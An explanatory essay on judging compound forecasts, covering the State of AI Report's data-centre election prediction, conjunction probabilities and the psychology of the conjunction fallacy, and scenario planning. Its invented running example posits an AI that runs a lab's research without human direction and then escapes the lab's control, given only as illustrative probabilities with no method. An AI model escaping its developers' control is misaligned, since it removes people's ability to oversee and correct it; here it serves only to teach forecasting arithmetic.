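# Scoring AI predictions that combine obvious and speculative claims

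## What is a compound prediction?

A compound prediction is a forecast made of two or more claims that could come true or fail separately. Many public forecasts about AI have this form. A writer combines a claim that most informed people already accept (next year's models will be better than this year's) with one that few of them do (one of those models will escape from the company that built it). Readers who later judge the whole forecast often credit the unlikely claims with the success of the likely ones, or dismiss a good idea because one detail was wrong.

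State of AI Report is an annual review of AI research, business and politics. Its authors end each edition with roughly ten predictions for the following year, and in the next edition they grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. One prediction from 2025 began "Datacenter NIMBYism takes the US by storm" and continued "and sways certain midterm/gubernatorial elections in 2026". (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard"; data centres are the warehouses of computers on which AI runs.) These are two claims, because a protest movement can grow very large without changing who wins an election. The authors graded the forecast a partial. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* explains that opposition had become a campaign issue and critics had won primaries, but the effect on the November results "remained unresolved at publication". A partial gets half credit in one of their two published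 accuracy figures and none in the other. Even so, the forecast is listed first in State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*.

### The November results

Americans voted on 3 November 2026, and the first claim has held up, as far as a phrase as vague as "by storm" can be tested. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local ballot measures about data centres across ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that campaign spending on television advertisements that mentioned data centres exceeded $380 million, and that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) had already described scattered local protests growing into a national movement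 that crossed party lines.

The second claim is much harder to settle because "sways" implies causation. Kansas is the most likely case. Cindy Holscher, the Democrat running for governor, promised to pause new data centres. Her Republican opponent, Ty Masterson, opposed a statewide moratorium, and a pro-data-centre political committee spent a reported $1.5 million to back him. He lost by fewer than 8,000 votes, so 4,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result. But Gibbs (2026), in *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race*, found "no direct evidence" that the data centre issue drove the result.

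Voters' answers depended heavily on what pollsters asked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But in an October poll discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% called them the country's most important issue. A Republican pollster quoted in Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) ranked AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue. These numbers can all be right, because a voter can honestly call data centres a major factor and still vote as they would have anyway. Many Republicans in the CBS polls may have done this, since most Republicans did not want a data centre in their area and they voted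 overwhelmingly for Republicans.

The pattern of winners and losers doesn't isolate the effect of data centres either. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans known at that point to have lost had strongly pro-AI records. But support for data centres also tracks party, and this was a bad election for Republicans in general. A more useful test would compare these Republicans with others in similar seats who had been less supportive of AI. Grossmann (2026), in *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, found that Democrats gained nearly everywhere and that few politicians did much better or worse than their party. Such a uniform swing leaves little room for data centres to have decided many individual races, though they could still have had a small effect in a close one, or a slight effect across the whole country.

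Reason also acknowledged that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. One explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so nobody could stand out by opposing them. An issue can change what every candidate promises without changing the margin between them. ABC News reported that David Crowley, a Democrat in Wisconsin, came to support a moratorium under pressure from his Republican opponent.

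A month after the vote, the second claim is plausible, especially for Kansas, but unproven. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, is more careful in its text than in its headline, saying that Republican ties to the AI industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses. Whether the claim counts as true depends largely on the standard of proof. Before the election, State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* proposed to accept a campaign advertisement, debate, poll, candidate platform or post-election analysis showing that a project had "materially shaped" a race. An advertisement can show that a candidate thought the issue was worth spending money on, but not that the issue changed who won.

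### Components, probabilities and baselines

A component is one claim within a compound prediction, stated so that someone can judge it true or false. Call the national backlash A, and call it B if that backlash sways at least one election. The forecast is a conjunction, the claim that several things all happen. A conjunction can never be more probable than any one of its parts, because every way for A and B to happen together is also a way for A to happen. The rule for working out its probability is

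P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

where P(B|A) is a conditional probability: the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in autumn 2025 a national backlash had a probability of 0.8, and that such a backlash, if it came, had a 0.3 chance of swaying an election. The forecast as a whole then had a probability of 0.24. The "if it came" matters. Without a backlash there is no B, so the probability of B taken on its own is also 0.24. Someone who multiplied 0.8 by 0.24 would get 0.19 and would have counted the same doubt twice.

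B is itself a disjunction, the claim that at least one of several things happens. A disjunction is at least as probable as any of its members, and often much more probable. If the issue of data centres had an independent one-in-ten chance of deciding each of ten close races, the chance that it decided at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So a person can reasonably believe that the issue swayed some election in 2026 without being able to say which one.

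The remaining idea is the baseline, the probability that an informed outsider would have given a component when the forecast was made. Baselines are hard to establish after the fact. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 report on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described most of that year's predictions as "matters of course" and gave three examples. The first was the data-centre forecast. The second was that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, which State of AI Report later graded a miss. The third, that a film made with AI would find a large audience, was part of a forecast that ended as a partial. None of the three supposedly obvious predictions became a full hit. Reason, looking back after the election, took the opposite view of data centres, describing them as a "practical non-issue" only a year earlier. There were signs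 of opposition by then, as State of AI Report noted: Tucson's city council had rejected a large project by 7 votes to 0 in August 2025. But one council's vote did not establish that opposition was national. Nobody in this dispute had written down a probability in advance, and calling a prediction obvious is a poor substitute for doing so.

### How speculative claims get credit they didn't earn

Unearned credit is credit given to a speculative component because obvious components of the same forecast came true. Its crudest source is hit-counting, grading a forecast by the share of its components that came true, regardless of their difficulty. A forecaster who makes nine safe claims and one wild one scores 90% if only the wild one fails. A reader who knows only that score will take the forecaster's next wild claim more seriously than it deserves.

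Giving half a mark when only the easy half comes true has a similar effect. With the made-up numbers above, a forecaster who predicts only B can expect 0.24 of a mark. If the same forecaster predicts "A and B" under this rule, the expected mark is 0.24 for the cases in which both come true, plus half of 0.56 for the cases in which the backlash arrives but sways nothing, which makes 0.52. The expected mark more than doubles, even though "A and B" is no more probable than B alone.

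Another prediction in that edition has the same shape as the data-centre forecast. State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order in December that targeted state laws through lawsuits and funding pressure. The Court did not make the predicted ruling, and the report graded the prediction as partial. It would have been remarkable for an order, a legal challenge and a Supreme Court decision all to happen within about a year, but the scorecard shows only that the prediction was half right. To its credit, the report grades its predictions in public and tells readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

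A prediction also gets unearned credit when people treat early hits as proof of its later steps. Before the midterms, State of AI Report called the 2025 elections "strong leading indicators". Virginia had elected a governor who wanted data centres to pay their fair share for power, and Georgia's voters had removed two utility regulators in races dominated by electricity bills and data-centre demand. Both results are evidence for the claim about 2026, but they are not equally strong. Voters choosing a utility regulator are choosing someone to deal with this subject, whereas a race for governor or Congress involves many other issues. The 46 local victories have the same limitation as the regulator races. They show what people think of data centres when they vote on them directly, but a Republican can vote against a data centre and for a Republican governor on the same day.

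### The opposite mistake

One failed detail can also discredit a sound central claim. In 2018 the same forecasters predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded the prediction a miss in 2019, but State of AI Report observed that chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. A 2019 forecast predicted both a major breakthrough in quantum computing at Google and the founding of at least five start-ups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough came, but the graders could find only about four start-ups, so they graded the forecast a partial.

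State of AI Report defends strictness about dates by arguing that a forecast that can't be wrong about timing isn't a forecast. That is a fair reason to score the date strictly, but the direction of events is a separate component, and anyone deciding whether to listen to these forecasters about chips would want to know which of the two had failed.

Sceptics can also pad their forecasts with safe negatives, which are claims that something dramatic won't happen when hardly anyone expected it to. In 2019 the forecasters predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million, about a tenth of the threshold, and State of AI Report counts the prediction as a hit. It also counts as hits the predictions that Nvidia's challengers would fail to dent its position and that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond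 voluntary commitments. These may have been worth making, but a prediction that things will stay roughly as they are needs a baseline as much as an alarming one does. The forecasters concede that predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". Their 2024 prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off was sceptical but took a real risk, and it failed when investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

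### A running example

An invented forecast makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Its numbers are also invented and are not estimates of what will happen. The forecaster publishes a story about 2027 with four components. Two are easy to predict: a leading lab releases a stronger model, and spending on AI computing rises. Claim B is that a lab lets AI run its research without human direction. Claim C is that this AI then escapes the lab's control.

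| Component | Baseline | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A leading lab releases a stronger model | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Spending on AI computing rises | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B: a lab lets AI run its research without human direction | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C: the AI then escapes the lab's control, given B | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The figures for C are probabilities conditional on B, so they don't cover how likely an escape would be in a lab where people still direct the research. For simplicity, the example treats the easy claims as independent of each other and of the remaining claims. In reality, a collapse in spending would probably make B less likely, but at a probability of 0.95 the simplification has little effect on the result.

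The forecaster gives the whole story a probability of 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 28%. The informed outsider gives it 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.9%. The forecaster thinks the story is about 31 times as probable as the outsider does. Claim B accounts for a factor of 3 and claim C for a factor of 10, while the two easy claims together account for a factor of only 1.04. Yet the outsider also gives a 90% chance that both easy claims will come true, in which case anyone who only counts correct claims would score the story at least two out of four.

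## Why do likely details make an unlikely claim sound probable?

In the invented forecast above, the informed outsider gives a 20% chance that a lab lets AI run its research without human direction. Adding "and a leading lab releases a stronger model" cannot raise that figure, and here it lowers it to 19%. Yet when people judge claims like these by feel, they often think the longer one is more probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy and have studied it since the 1970s, but they still disagree about its cause. This disagreement matters here because only some of the proposed causes would lead people to give a speculative claim credit for an obvious one.

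### The Linda problem

The best-known demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear protests. People ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement." Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. Yet between 85% and 90% of each group ranked it higher, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics did hardly any better than undergraduates with no training.

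Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to spot the problem when they saw both statements together. That didn't happen, so they tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations". They cut the list to the two relevant statements, and 85% of 142 students still chose the longer one. They showed students the correct argument next to a bad one (that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller), and 65% found the bad one more convincing. When the short statement was reworded to say that Linda the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, 57% still got it wrong. When people were asked which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% did. Only graduate students who had taken several statistics courses mostly got it right, and 36% of them still got it wrong.

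Experts made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising doctors short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. Shortness of breath is typical of such a patient, and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average across the cases, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone. Many AI forecasts similarly combine something readers fully expect with something they don't.

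### Forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put questions about the following year to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A different group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating the average.)

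The forecasters also gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman had found the same pattern that April among 245 students in British Columbia. The students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

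All three added details are causes, and none of them was very likely. An invasion of Poland, for example, was itself a bold prediction. So these results show that a plausible cause can make a story more believable, which is relevant to any forecast that explains how one event leads to the next. They don't show what happens when a forecaster adds a very likely claim to an unlikely one.

### Resemblance and causes

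Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda result mainly by representativeness, which means that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches their picture of the person or process involved. Linda sounds like a feminist, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller". When Tversky and Kahneman removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

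An added detail can also make a claim seem more probable by suggesting a cause for it, rather than by matching a description. In one test, students read about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. They judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement was chosen by 58% of them. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the person over 55 to an unrelated Mr G., 29% chose the longer statement. Each fact was as probable as before, but Mr G.'s age did not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

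Adding a motive can also make a claim sound more probable. Students read about a businessman under police investigation, and 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", the figure rose to 50%. The motive made the claim easier to believe but also narrower, since he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

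When one event could cause another, people may start answering a different question. Asked how likely an invasion and a diplomatic break are, they think about how likely a break would be if there were an invasion. This conditional probability, P(B|A), can be high even when an invasion is very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people's estimates shift towards this higher number without matching it. In a version of the health survey that asked for percentages, people who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one.

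### Averaging where the rule is to multiply

Unlike resemblance or causation, averaging could explain why an obvious claim makes a speculative one seem more probable even when the two have little connection. If people combine the two probabilities by taking something like an average, the near-certain claim will always raise the result above the speculative claim's own probability, whereas multiplying by a probability can never raise it.

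Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version in which the less likely part gets most of the weight:

judged P(A and B) = 0.8 × the lower probability + 0.2 × the higher probability

In the running example, someone who gives 0.20 to AI running a lab's research and 0.95 to the release of a stronger model would, under this rule, give the pair 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.35. The correct answer is 0.19. If the added claim were a coin toss, the rule would give only 0.26, so the most obvious details raise the estimate most.

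To test whether people do this, Nilsson and colleagues used coloured boxes of marbles, which offered no personality to match and no causal story to follow. Twenty-nine students sampled marbles from each box to learn how many were solid and how many striped. They then estimated the chance of drawing particular pairs, such as a solid marble from one box and a striped one from another. About half the time, they gave the pair a higher probability than its less likely part. More practice made them better at ranking the pairs by probability, but they still overestimated those probabilities by about 17 percentage points. After the first round, 19 students had answers consistent enough to analyse, and the weighted average fit the estimates of 14 of them better than multiplication did. After the second round, the difference between the two rules was no longer statistically significant.

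Other experiments had similar results. In *Linda is not a bearded lady*, Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009) used the averaging rule to predict that adding a likely component should raise the judged probability of a conjunction. Their four experiments generally supported the rule's predictions. In *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, 73.9% of answers were wrong when a likely claim was combined with an unlikely one, compared with 58.4% when both were likely or both unlikely. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people to estimate numerical probabilities for events made up of three independent parts. Fewer than half consistently gave the whole event a probability no higher than that of its least likely part.

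Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, attribute the habit to people taking in one piece of information at a time and adjusting a running estimate up or down. This works for addition, where a new item always has the same effect, but not for multiplication, where the right adjustment depends on the estimate so far. Multiplying by 0.1, for example, means subtracting 0.81 from 0.9 but only 0.45 from 0.5. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and when they presented the problems in logarithms, the conjunction fallacy nominally disappeared. They say "nominally" because people can get the right answer this way without understanding it any better.

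Averaging the probabilities of a claim's parts can be reasonable. According to Sundh and Denrell, in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, a weighted average can correlate better with the true joint probabilities than multiplication does when people know the separate probabilities only roughly. But correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high overall, so a reader who averages might rank several AI stories in a sensible order and still greatly overestimate the probability of each.

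### Evidence against simple averaging

The average of two probabilities always lies between them, but people sometimes judge a combined claim to be more probable than both of its parts, or less probable than both. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds, and 48% thought it more probable that he would run the second half in under 1:55 *and* finish in under four minutes than that he would do either one. People judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half, because the halves clash. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no formula based only on the separate probabilities can predict these judgements, although they allowed that averaging might cause some of the errors, especially when people have the separate probabilities as numbers.

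The most direct test of padding, though small, also weighs against the averaging account. In *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Jarvstad and Hahn (2009) gave 60 Cardiff students a description of Bill, who sounds like an accountant and not at all like a jazz musician. With one likely and one unlikely statement, 12 of 20 students made the error. Adding a second likely statement left the count at 12 of 20, and adding a second unlikely one instead lowered it to 9, too small a drop to mean much. They also report that an earlier experiment by Teigen and colleagues, using Linda, found no increase from an extra likely detail. But the Cardiff students didn't rate the added "likely" statement reliably above 50 out of 100, so it was a poor stand-in for something nearly everyone expects, such as a rise in spending on AI computing.

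Averaging probably best describes how people judge a combined claim when its parts have little to do with each other, as with marbles. When the parts fit together or clash, that relation can raise or lower the judgement. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991), in *Representativeness and conjoint probability*, compared resemblance with mistaken rules for combining probabilities as explanations of the conjunction fallacy. Juslin and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the fallacy is just as common where resemblance can't be the cause. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* combines weighted averaging with a second influence, how strongly the available evidence supports the added claim. That would make a forecast most persuasive when readers have just seen its easy parts in the news.

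Recent work also suggests more than one cause. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes a game used by Fisk and Slattery. A single player has two blue chips and eight red ones and must draw a blue. The opposing team has two players, who must both draw a blue. One has the same chips as the single player, and the other has eight blues and two reds. The team's chance is 16% and the single player's is 20%. Fisk and Slattery found that 29% of adults expected the team to win, compared with 9% when the single player had eight blues instead of two.

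Marshall and Meins ran three studies with this kind of game and with descriptions of people. Adults who made more errors on one task tended to make more on the other, which suggests some shared cause. But asking adults to think aloud reduced only their errors on the descriptions. In their 2024 work, adults and children aged 10 and 11 made more errors when given background information about a character, but younger children did not.

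### Did people misread the questions?

Some psychologists think much of the supposed fallacy is a misunderstanding. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. "Probable" can also mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech. *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (1991) puts the rate of genuine fallacies between 0% and 38%, far below Tversky and Kahneman's figures.

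Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this. They asked 62 of the doctors how they had interpreted a symptom, and 60 said they took it to be among the patient's symptoms, not the only one. They also ran a gamble that used neither "and" nor "probable", which makes its result hard to attribute to how people interpret wording in conversation. Students imagined a die with four green faces and two red ones, rolled 20 times, and chose a sequence that would win them $25 if it appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter sequence did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had a higher share of green.

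The "but not a feminist" reading doesn't work well as an objection to the Istanbul study either. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiments, points out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nothing prompted them to read the short one as "suspension but no invasion".

People may also judge a statement more probable because it is informative. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, even though it is less likely to be right. They doubted that a preference for informative statements explained the errors in numerical estimates and bets. It is still reasonable to value an AI forecast for its detail, as long as that value isn't presented as a probability.

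The longest argument has been over whether the error disappears when people estimate how many women like Linda are bank tellers, instead of the probability that one woman is. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer held that it does. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that counting helps only by making it easier to notice that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They asked students to imagine 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description. Of the students who estimated both numbers, 64% gave no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. But when separate groups each estimated one of the numbers, the median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.

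Ralph Hertwig, who had argued alongside Gigerenzer, then designed experiments with Kahneman, and Barbara Mellers served as arbiter. The three published the results in 2001. Hertwig suspected that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, so he expected the error to disappear with the wording "bank tellers and are feminists". The experiments also described James, a rebellious son of artists who went to Asia to learn crafts, and asked how many people like him were Republicans and artists. According to *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the results supported Kahneman in two of the three experiments for Linda but in only one for James.

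Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 participants, each of whom saw only one version of the question. The last column of this table applies the 0.8 and 0.2 weights from the marble experiments to their averages.

| Out of 100 people like... | Likely claim | Unlikely claim | Both | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | 58.4 feminists | 9.9 bank tellers | 18.8 | 19.6 |
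| James | 36.2 artists | 18.4 Republicans | 15.2 | 21.9 |

For Linda, participants still made the error, expecting almost twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers. The clearer wording, "and are", made little difference (19.6 instead of 18.8), and the weighted average is very close to both figures. For James, participants expected slightly fewer Republican artists than Republicans, as the rule requires, and the weighted average is well off. This may be because people find a Republican artist, like the bored jazz player, harder to imagine than a feminist bank teller, but the experiment didn't establish this. A likely detail can evidently make an unlikely claim seem much more probable, but it doesn't always do so.

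### A route the forecasters had overlooked

A better defence of the Istanbul forecasters is that those who read only about a diplomatic break may never have thought of Poland. The others learned from the question how a break might happen, and could sensibly have given a higher estimate. If so, their 0.47% may have been fair and the first group's 0.14% too low.

Tversky and Kahneman's comments fit this. They described the earthquake as a "reminder" of how a flood could happen, and they suspected that the oil effect was smaller because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. In 1996 they accepted that when separate groups answer, nobody can say that any particular person made an error, but they maintained that the answers still don't come from a coherent set of beliefs. That is true of the two groups taken together, but the comparison can't show which group was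 further from the truth.

So readers can learn something from a detailed story. Someone who now gives 0.47% to an invasion followed by a break should give at least 0.47% to a break for any reason, and more if it could happen in other ways. But this defence doesn't apply to padding. The detail that a leading lab will release a stronger model doesn't show an informed reader a new way for the outcome to happen.

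### What reduces the error

In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applies these experiments to futurists. He wants readers to feel each added detail as a burden and ask, "How do we know this detail?" One of his examples is a theory that universes replicate through black holes that advanced civilisations manufacture. Evidence that universes replicate is not evidence for the civilisations, "though it is all told as one story". He also suggests measuring improbability in bits, which replaces multiplying with adding, the same switch that Juslin and colleagues tested. A claim with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of improbability and an independent claim with a probability of 1/16 has four, so the two together have five bits, or a probability of 1/32.

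Yudkowsky's advice to examine details separately is sound, but his suggestion that the forecasters should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four on seeing the word "and" is too crude as a general rule. A detail should lower the total by exactly as much as its conditional probability requires. In the running example, a stronger model should multiply the story's probability by 0.95, while the AI's escape from the lab should multiply it by 0.05. He also treats representativeness as the established cause, which is hard to reconcile with the marbles.

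The most useful evidence on remedies comes from small changes to Tversky and Kahneman's health survey question. They asked students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In some versions, students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. In others, they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. The table shows how many students gave a higher figure for men over 55 who had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one.

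| | Percentages | Number out of 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, then both | 65% | 25% |
| With the over-55s estimated separately first | 31% | 11% |

In their 1996 article, Kahneman and Tversky attribute the 11% to reversing the order of the questions, but according to the original report, these students had estimated the number of men over 55 first. Seeing the parts also helped in the marble experiments. When Nilsson and colleagues showed students their own estimates for each box while they judged the pairs, the average overestimate fell from 20 percentage points to 8. Some students still gave the pair too high a probability on more than nine trials in ten.

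A reader can apply this to a forecast by imagining 100 versions of 2027. In the running example, the outsider would expect AI to run a lab's research in 20 of them. A leading lab would also release a stronger model in 19 of those 20, and the AI would escape in one. This may not work as well as it did in the health survey, where students counted men rather than imaginary years. The method also depends on estimating the parts separately, since the students who saw only the feminist bank tellers were counting too, and their estimates were still too high to be consistent with the other group's.

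## Do written scenarios improve forecasts or inflate confidence?

Companies and governments often write detailed stories about the future. This looks risky, given how much a plausible cause raised the estimates of the forecasters in Istanbul. Defenders of the practice reply that planners use the stories to test plans, not to predict. Experiments haven't settled whether the stories make people overconfident. In a large forecasting tournament, training in scenarios improved accuracy somewhat, and training in probability improved it more.

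### Several futures or one best guess

Scenario planning means writing several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities, and asking how a plan would do in each. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces it to American and French government agencies in the 1950s. The oil company Shell adopted it in the late 1960s, and other companies took notice when Shell coped well with the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

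*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of scenario planning. Planners choose an issue, list the forces that could affect it and draw diagrams of how those forces influence one another. They pick the two groups of forces that seem most uncertain and most important, and give each group two extreme but plausible outcomes. They then write a story for each of the four combinations. An AI company might choose spending on computing and government restrictions on research, then ask how its plans would fare in each scenario.

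This approach suits what Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. They recommend starting with a policy, testing it in a very large number of scenarios and looking for the ones in which it fails. They estimate probabilities only at the end, and often only roughly. Suppose policy A beats policy B whenever climate sensitivity (the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide) is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. To choose between the policies, a government then has to agree only on which side of 3.5°C is more likely.

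The forecaster in the running example offers a single story as a best guess and gives it a probability of 28%, so a reader can ask whether that is too high. The question makes less sense for one of four planning scenarios, because nobody presented it as likely.

People who weren't involved in the planning, though, easily miss this difference. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, describes a scenario that began in 2002, when a Defense Department planning office asked consultants how abrupt climate change might affect national security. The consultants imagined a sudden cooling that would lower temperatures in Europe by 6°F by 2020, with shortages creating 400 million migrants. They acknowledged that this pushed the boundaries of the plausible, and they gave no probability because they wanted to sketch a worst case. After the scenario became public in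 2004, the London Observer used it to criticise the United States for staying out of the Kyoto Protocol, and other newspapers suggested that the government had suppressed it.

### Morgan and Keith's critique

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleague David Keith argued in 2008 that storylines can mislead the analysts who use them as well as the public. Morgan restated their case in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future* (2010). Adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. As a result, they are too sure of the future and consider too narrow a range of possibilities.

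These two effects can shift a reader's estimates in opposite directions. A reader absorbed in a story may overrate the path it describes, while one who finds the path far-fetched may dismiss the outcome along with it. In the running example, an AI escapes after a lab lets it run research without human direction. Someone who thinks no lab would do that could conclude that escape is nearly impossible, without considering that an AI might escape from a lab where people still direct the research.

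Morgan also quoted W. Larry Gregory, an advocate of scenarios, who saw their ability to make an event seem more likely as an advantage and thought it could be "useful for gaining acceptance of a forecast". Morgan found this statement very troubling and almost certainly true.

Morgan's main alternative to writing stories is bounding analysis, in which an analyst lists everything that might make a quantity high and everything that might make it low, and asks critics to review the lists repeatedly. His former student Vanessa Schweizer did this for American electricity demand in 2050. She assumed that the economy would grow by between 1.8% and 3.3% a year for 40 years, which would make it about 2.0 to 3.7 times as large. She combined this with a high and a low figure for the electricity used per dollar of output, and added rough estimates for developments such as electric cars and desalination.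 The result was an upper and a lower bound with no story connecting them. Morgan also suggests choosing an outcome that matters and working backwards to what would have to happen to produce it. This makes people search for the routes that a single story hides, although a list can still omit something nobody thought of.

Morgan argues that new methods are needed because past forecasts of American energy use were so inaccurate. That record is a good reason for humility, but it doesn't show that storylines caused the errors. The case against storylines depends more on psychological experiments like those in the previous section, few of which tested people who were comparing several scenarios.

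### Should the UN's emission scenarios have had probabilities?

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines about how the world might develop. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* called all 40 scenarios "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

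The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had urged the group to include probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that policy analysts needed them to judge how serious the threat was, and would otherwise have to work them out for themselves. Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess which was most likely.

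According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many users did what Schneider had predicted and simply assumed the probabilities they needed, for example by counting scenarios or spreading probability evenly over the whole range. Counting is a poor method because the number of scenarios with high emissions depends on how many the modellers decided to write. The developers had called their six main scenarios "equally sound" and denied that this meant "equally likely", but they never explained what it did mean.

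Specifying what the probability applies to resolves part of the dispute. A scenario that gives an exact emissions figure for every year is one line through a continuous range of possibilities, and as Morgan explains, any single line has a probability of zero. It still makes sense to ask about a range, such as how likely emissions in 2100 are to exceed the 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the high scenarios. For the same reason, nobody needs to estimate the chance that every sentence of an AI story comes true. People can instead give a probability to a broader claim such as "A lab lets AI run its research by the end of 2027", which could come true in many different ways.

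The opponents of probabilities also argued that a forecast about society can change what society does, so an alarming probability might lead to policies that make it wrong. *Global-Change Scenarios* replies that a scenario without a probability can do the same. The opponents argued too that nobody can know the probabilities of social and economic futures. The report replies that people routinely make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, and can express deeper uncertainty with wider ranges. But it concedes that such projections work less well for technological innovation and that very wide ranges may be of little use, and both concessions apply to AI.

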